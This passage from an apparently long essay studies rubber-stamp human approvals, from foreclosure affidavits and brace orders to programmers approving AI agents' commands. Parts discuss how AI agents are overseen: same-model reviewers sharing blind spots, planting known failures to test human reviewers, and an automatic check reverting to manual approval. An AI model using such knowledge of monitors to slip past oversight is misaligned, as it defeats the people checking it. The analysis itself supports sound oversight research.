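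Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai website. People had let all of those bugs through, so the checks are useful, but they would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

Clinton and paddo disagree about how much protection several automated reviewers give. Clinton says that agents with separate, narrow tasks do not share blind spots. paddo replies that all the reviewers are versions of the same model, so "if Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it". In paddo's records, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. One of the bugs was a refund that the software counted twice.

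paddo calls this "a signal, not a benchmark". The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. About a quarter of the other models' findings were also wrong. Still, the objection is the same as apenwarr's to a second human inspector, that two checks multiply their protection only if they fail in different places. It can be answered by using a different model, without bringing back the human reader.

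Reading code also teaches people how it works, which tests cannot do. Wang gives review two purposes: finding faults and building a shared understanding of the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says nobody now keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. That may matter little while agents can find and fix the faults. If an agent can't fix one, the company will need someone who understands the code, and fewer people will have read it.

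apenwarr, who favours fewer layers of review, also thinks that a company can't just stop. He describes developers who produce a prototype quickly, ask the AI to fix its bugs, and find that every fix causes as many new ones. The stronger case for replacing line-by-line reading therefore covers changes that a company can test and reverse, and whose failure it would notice. For payments, private data and the update system, the arguments for a careful human reader remain, though Vercel's incident shows that requiring an approval does not guarantee one.

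### What programmers do instead

Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to PyTorchKR. Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person.

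Employees responded by monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, which the report calls meta-work. The share of this work rose from 10% to 22% in about a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) notes that the figure comes from summaries of chats and may not describe the whole working week.

Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An employee who spent 22% of the week on meta-work, all of it reading, would get through about 44% of the output. Employees probably read less than that, since meta-work includes other tasks, and engineers' agents presumably produce more.

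Coordination takes up some of the remaining time. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a software engineer's commentary, Hochstein (2026) recognizes this from research on industrial automation since the 1980s, which holds that new automation changes people's work instead of just reducing it. He also notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the 80% is a poor reason to make people approve things faster, because an idle agent does little harm compared with a bad approval.

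At Anthropic, the people doing this work are increasingly experienced. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and of technical staff from 21% to 14%. Hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on the ability to write code. The report attributes the change to AI, though Anthropic's growing fame may also have attracted more senior applicants. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives and framing, and the newspaper noted that the company could list on the stock market as soon as November.

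Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes milder effects at other employers, based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its models. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often required reorganising people's roles. Because the sample includes only Anthropic's customers, it probably misses companies that tried AI and gave it up. The interviews also cannot show how many people the companies would otherwise have hired, or how many of the reorganised jobs consist mainly of approving what agents produce.

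## How the cases compare, and what they imply for paid human work

The table compares the nine cases, using the best-documented signer or company in each, so the figures are examples rather than averages for a profession. Blank cells mean the information is unknown. "At most" marks a time calculated by dividing a signer's working hours by the number of items signed.

| Case | Review time per item | Approval rate | Pay per signature | Who paid the signer | Who could detect an unread signature | Usual sanction |
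|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure affidavits (GMAC) | 72 seconds at most | | Salary | The mortgage servicer | A borrower's lawyer, by questioning the signer under oath | Orders and settlements against the company |
| Engineers' seals | | | | The client or the engineer's employer | A licensing board that asks for the calculations | Reprimand and a fine, $1,500 in Texas |
| Doctors' brace orders (Becerril) | 26 seconds | 100% | $20 | The company that sold the signed orders | Investigators with the portal's logs | Prison |
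| Insurance denials (Cigna) | 1.2 seconds | | | The insurer | The insurer, from its own records | None so far |
| Trademark filings (Weibo Zhang) | 9 minutes at most | | $40–$60 | Filing agents | The trademark office, in part, from filing data | Reprimand or suspension |
| Court papers (Pressler's debt suits) | 4 seconds | 98.5% | | The law firm | A debtor who sued and obtained the firm's records | At most $5 a suit, paid by the firm and two partners |
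| Search warrants (Utah) | 3 minutes (median) | 98% | Salary | The state | Anyone with the court's timestamps | None known |
| Pap smears | 4.8 minutes at the legal limit | | Per slide at some laboratories before 1988 | The laboratory | A senior reader who re-reads a tenth of normal slides | The laboratory re-reads that day's slides |
| AI agents' commands (Claude Code) | | 97% | None | | The agent's maker, by planting dangerous commands | |

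### Testing the usual explanations

Volume explains some of these cases. Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC and the Cigna doctors who signed in batches could not have read what they signed, even if they had wanted to. But David Becerril had time to review his brace orders, and the average Utah judge in the study by de Figueiredo and colleagues reviewed 281 warrants in almost three years, or about two a week.

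The cases of the brace doctors, the trademark lawyers and the Pap mills involved payment per item. Stephan and the judges earned salaries, and the programmers earn nothing for approving a command. Payment per item probably attracts people who are willing to sign quickly, but people on salaries also sign quickly.

In six of the nine cases, whoever paid the signer wanted the signature. But nearly every client pays their own engineer or lawyer, and many get careful work, so it is more useful to ask whether the payer loses anything when the signer misses an error. A company that commissions a bridge wants it to stand up, but the agents who paid Weibo Zhang wanted a lawyer's name on a form, and someone else would bear the loss if the application was false. Even this does not explain the programmers, who approved commands that could damage their own files.

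Errors are probably rare among warrants, Pap smears and agents' commands, and people who see long runs of good items tend to stop looking. But bad items were common among brace orders and cheap trademark applications, and the signers approved them anyway.

The chance of detection was low in nearly every case in the table. The best counterexample is the invented citation, which lawyers keep filing even though any opponent can look it up in a minute or two. In several cases a computer was already recording how long people took, but the organisation that held the record gained from the speed or never looked at the record. Real Time's portal, Cigna's software and Pressler's case system all contained the evidence years before an outsider saw it.

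Only the Pap smear readers had a legal cap on their workload, so comparing the cases cannot show how much the lack of a cap matters in the others. A cap would have made no difference to judges who had only two warrants a week to review.

Money and concealment therefore explain most of the cases in the table, but not those of the judges or the programmers. Habit may matter more for them. Utah's judges use the same software and get similar requests, yet their review times differ. About half had a median of three minutes or less, twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few had a median of around one minute. After controlling for other factors, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that former defence lawyers approved warrants more than two minutes faster than other judges. They had expected former prosecutors to be faster. These are only correlations, and the researchers suggest that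 former defence lawyers may know where warrants usually go wrong.

### Fraud, overload and inattention

One way to distinguish fraud from overload is to ask whether the signer would have checked more with more time. Becerril had the time and never contacted a patient, so hiring a second doctor to halve his queue would have changed nothing. Stephan believed he was following company policy, so he might have checked more if GMAC had given him ten colleagues.

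Daily signing counts alone can mislead because they don't show whether the signer could have taken on less work. Canchola, the doctor who signed about 80 brace orders per working day, could have accepted fewer, whereas Stephan's employer set his volume and Cigna set Debby Day's.

The penalties roughly follow this distinction. Courts sent the brace doctors to prison, while regulators mostly pursued the mortgage servicers rather than their signers. But being overloaded only partly excuses someone who swears to personal knowledge they don't have.

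Nobody has accused the judges or the programmers of dishonesty, and many of them had time to read what they approved. Hiring more people, the obvious remedy for overload, would do little to help them.

### Careful signers leave no record

Most of these cases came to light because somebody sued, prosecuted or leaked documents. They therefore tend to leave out people who reviewed carefully, such as a lawyer who rejected a doubtful trademark specimen and so never appeared in a disciplinary order.

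The scandals show how a signature loses its meaning, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Suppose the trademark office catches ten lawyers signing without reading. Its published orders would look the same whether 50 of 1,000 lawyers did this or 500, because the orders cover only the lawyers who were caught.

The better evidence comes from complete records. The Utah data include every warrant request, and Frakes and Wasserman followed examiners across the whole patent office. These sources give a milder picture than the scandals. The Utah judges' median review time of three minutes is short, but it is 45 times as long as the four seconds Pressler's lawyer spent on Daniel Bock's case.

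Gaps in what gets studied can also hide bad signing. There are no figures for how long engineers review work before sealing it or how often they approve it, probably because nobody has looked. The company data are biased in a different way, because Anthropic and Vercel published theirs to justify asking people for fewer approvals.

### How many jobs a signature supports

Suppose a law requires a licensed person's signature on each of 100,000 documents a year, and each signer can spend 1,500 hours a year reviewing them. The table shows the work this creates at three review speeds, before and after AI multiplies the number of documents by ten.

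| Time per document | Hours for 100,000 | Signers | Hours for 1 million | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 seconds, Becerril's average | 722 | 0.5 | 7,222 | 5 |
| 4.8 minutes, the pace of the Pap smear limit | 8,000 | 5 | 80,000 | 53 |
| 15 minutes, assumed to be a real review | 25,000 | 17 | 250,000 | 167 |

If signers keep spending 15 minutes on each document, the tenfold rise in documents creates 150 jobs. If they instead spend only 26 seconds, the number of jobs falls from 17 to five. At that speed, the number of documents would have to rise about 35-fold to keep 17 people employed.

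The 167 jobs are an upper limit, because real review costs $15 per document at $60 an hour. Someone who can produce a document for $1 with AI may not submit it if the review adds $15. If only 400,000 documents arrived at that price, they would support 67 signers. Cigna's choice between paying small claims and reviewing them by hand suggests that companies do respond to review costs in this way.

Signing with little or no review can pay extremely well per hour, as it did for Becerril. At his $20 a document, a million signatures cost buyers $20 million, whether or not the signers read anything. Five hasty signers would get about $4 million each, while 167 careful ones would get about $120,000 each.

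Competition should push the fee down, which drives out careful signers first. At $1 a document, a careful signer earns $4 an hour, while a hasty one still earns $138. In the trademark cases, the fee settled at $10 to $60, compared with a normal charge of $775.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, updated November 2026) suggests that signing can be a small part of an occupation. The study used a language model to split 19,281 tasks from US jobs into smaller steps and estimate the time for each. By these estimates, decisions and judgment took about 6% of all task time. In preparing a tax return, authorising it for submission took 8% of the time and talking to the client 12%.

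A model then rated which steps AI agents could complete alone, and only those two remained for people. A preparer who did nothing else could handle five times as many returns, so the number of returns would have to rise fivefold to keep everyone employed. The steps rated as ones AI agents could complete alone include reviewing the finished return, which takes 15% of the time, so the preparer would authorise a return that software had both prepared and checked. These are a model's estimates, not measurements of people at work.

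Occupations do not yet seem to be shrinking in this way. Dominski and colleagues used the government's monthly household survey up to June 2026 and found that occupations where AI's abilities had grown most did not lose employment overall. However, the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of growth in exposure to AI, mostly in clerical and customer service jobs.

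Counting the jobs that the law protects also won't show how much paid human work will remain. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of work that AI agents could take over, flags tasks for which law, licence or liability "requires a human to perform or sign". An operation that a surgeon must perform and a form that a doctor must sign would get the same flag, though the operation takes hours and signing the form can take seconds.

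### Checking as the scarce human work

Some economists expect checking to become one of the main things people are paid to do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that computing power keeps making work cheaper to produce, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and on expertise that takes years to build. In high-stakes fields such as medicine and structural engineering, they expect clients to pay an experienced person to spot-check the machine's output and accept liability for it.

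Their model also explains when this does not happen. A firm chooses how much to spend on checking, B, to minimise

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

C(B) is the cost of checking, and L is the amount of work that AI agents do. People can verify a share s of that work, and s rises with B. The fraction of the agents' effort that departs from what people wanted is 1 − τ, and ℓ is how much the firm pays for harm from unverified work. If ℓ is close to zero, so is everything after the plus sign, and the firm checks as little as it can.

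The licensing office's numbers suggest how large the payment must be. If 2% of documents are bad and a $15 review catches 80% of the bad ones, the firm has to pay for an average of 62.5 reviews, or about $940, to catch one error. A firm that cares only about money will review if a missed error costs it more than that. A collapsed walkway costs the firm more, but a wrongly refused $350 blood test or a debt suit with a $5 penalty costs it less.

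Other researchers are confident that the law will keep people in these roles. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) predicts that human review will become a "permanent, legally mandated feature of the labor market". *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives the example of company accounts, which AI can draft but only a chartered accountant can certify. The foreclosure affidavits and the trademark rule suggest that a law can still require a signature after most of the work behind it has disappeared.

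In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) come closer to describing what happened in these cases. They think the law puts a floor under the value of accountable work. But they expect few workers to earn a premium for being human, and they name "liability laundering" as the main risk for those who sell accountability. The 2019 trademark rule created a floor, but it was $20 for some lawyers.

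*No Last Mile* (2026) bases its optimism on a different kind of checking. It argues that AI systems will keep needing human evaluation and auditing because the world changes and models' abilities go out of date. Companies need the results to make their products work, so they lose money if the evaluators don't actually check. This work may last longer than work that exists only because a form requires a signature.

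Catalini and colleagues worry that good checkers will become scarce, because AI takes over the junior work through which people become experts. Anthropic's shift towards senior hires fits this. The national figures fit less well, because the decline in young workers came mainly from office and customer service jobs, not technical ones. Catalini and colleagues, like the programmer paddo, also warn that AI systems which check each other miss the same errors. That may be true of subtle errors, but Anthropic found that its automatic check stopped far more of the obviously dangerous commands than people did.

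### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. She argues that the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. On this view, a company may value a human signer mainly as someone to blame.

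*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs and the nurse misses it, people blame the nurse.

The trademark rule comes closest to Elish's description. The office wanted a US lawyer on each application partly because it could not punish agents in Shenzhen, and it did suspend lawyers while the agents carried on. However, those lawyers could have refused the work. In other cases, the organisation was often punished more than the signer. Courts gave the organisers of the brace schemes longer sentences than the doctors, and the largest servicers, not their signers, paid for the mortgage settlement. Programmers who have to approve hundreds of commands a day may fit Elish's description better, because they lack the time, and sometimes the knowledge, to judge each one.

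In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as a scam that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim, not only to the company.

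*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI share responsibility for an error, people assign more of it to the person, even when they are that person themselves. Neither study involved a professional who had signed something, and a signature would probably increase the blame.

### Oversight as an excuse for bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 40 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm and concluded that people generally cannot provide the required oversight. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would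 then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

Cigna's denials support him, since a doctor's name made a code match look like a medical opinion. Without a doctor to sign the batches, Cigna would have had to defend the software's rule. Judges similarly trusted the figures in foreclosure affidavits because someone had sworn to them.

But signatures also helped expose some of the failures by identifying people, such as Stephan and the trademark lawyers, whom others could question. This helps only if someone questions them, and that may take years.

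Naito argues that nominal oversight matters even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because in high-stakes fields the total number of serious failures matters, not the rate. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% while volume rises from 100,000 items to a million, the number of bad items rises from 2,000 to 5,000. That is a good argument for admitting fewer items, but a weaker one where the extra items do a lot of good. A million mostly correct prescription renewals, for example, might help far more people than 5,000 errors hurt.

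### What the cases suggest about remedies

The Pap smear rule is the only case here that directly ties the number of jobs to the number of items. It works because the limit applies to each reader across employers, and because re-reading a day's slides costs the laboratory more than it saved. But a cap needs items of roughly equal size. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and ten pages to one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 cited references. If a cap counted applications, applicants could respond by writing longer ones.

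Naito instead proposes scoring each submission by things a computer can count, such as pages and claims, limiting the total score the institution accepts, and making people wait before submitting more. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. Most simulations lost that advantage if the effect wore off within about six years.

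Logged review times are easy to collect and have been the best evidence against hasty signers. They would be more useful if regulators received them routinely rather than only after a lawsuit. De Figueiredo and colleagues, who oppose a compulsory timer, also warn against pushing judges to hurry. They cite research on federal judges, who decide faster when their overdue cases are listed publicly, probably with some loss of quality.

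Random re-checks measure the quality of the review. An auditor who re-read 1,000 of the 100,000 approved documents at 15 minutes each would need 250 hours, or 1% of the time a full review would take. If 2% of the incoming documents were bad, the sample would contain about 20 bad ones if the signer had read nothing, and about four if the signer had caught 80%. The auditor has to be independent, since the servicers' own audits missed the basic failures.

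Testing reviewers with planted errors takes even less work, because the tester already knows the right answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known failures to the queue for AI approvals and tracking how many the reviewers catch. Undercover agents who posed as Medicare patients tested the brace doctors in much the same way. The paper also recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. A company that profits from fast approval has no reason to run such tests on its own signers, so a regulator or insurer would have to. Planting a false warrant application would also need safeguards to ensure that no one carried out the search.

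Claude Code offers some evidence for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions, since its users rejected plans far more often than single commands. Anthropic's automatic check similarly returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the user gets a request when something unusual has happened. Grouping items is not enough by itself. Cigna's doctors made one decision for every 50 claims and gave it less thought than they would have given 50 separate decisions.

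Personal liability works only when signers think punishment is likely, and the brace doctors apparently did not. Larger penalties are also limited by what a signer can pay. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes an occupation that bills about €55 an hour, in which the possible harm is roughly ten times what a single provider could bear. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim collect full damages from any company or user that did not take reasonable care in using generative AI. Companies can usually pay, and they decide how many people to hire and how much time to give them.

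Dropping the signature makes sense if nobody was reading and someone will notice the errors anyway, as with Vercel's low-risk code changes. This removes few paid hours, because signing without reading takes little time. But the public loses a named person whom a lawyer can question. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah without a doctor, partly replaces that person with malpractice insurance for its software's mistakes. An insurer that has to pay for those mistakes has a reason to check how often they happen. Real Time had no such reason when it paid Becerril.
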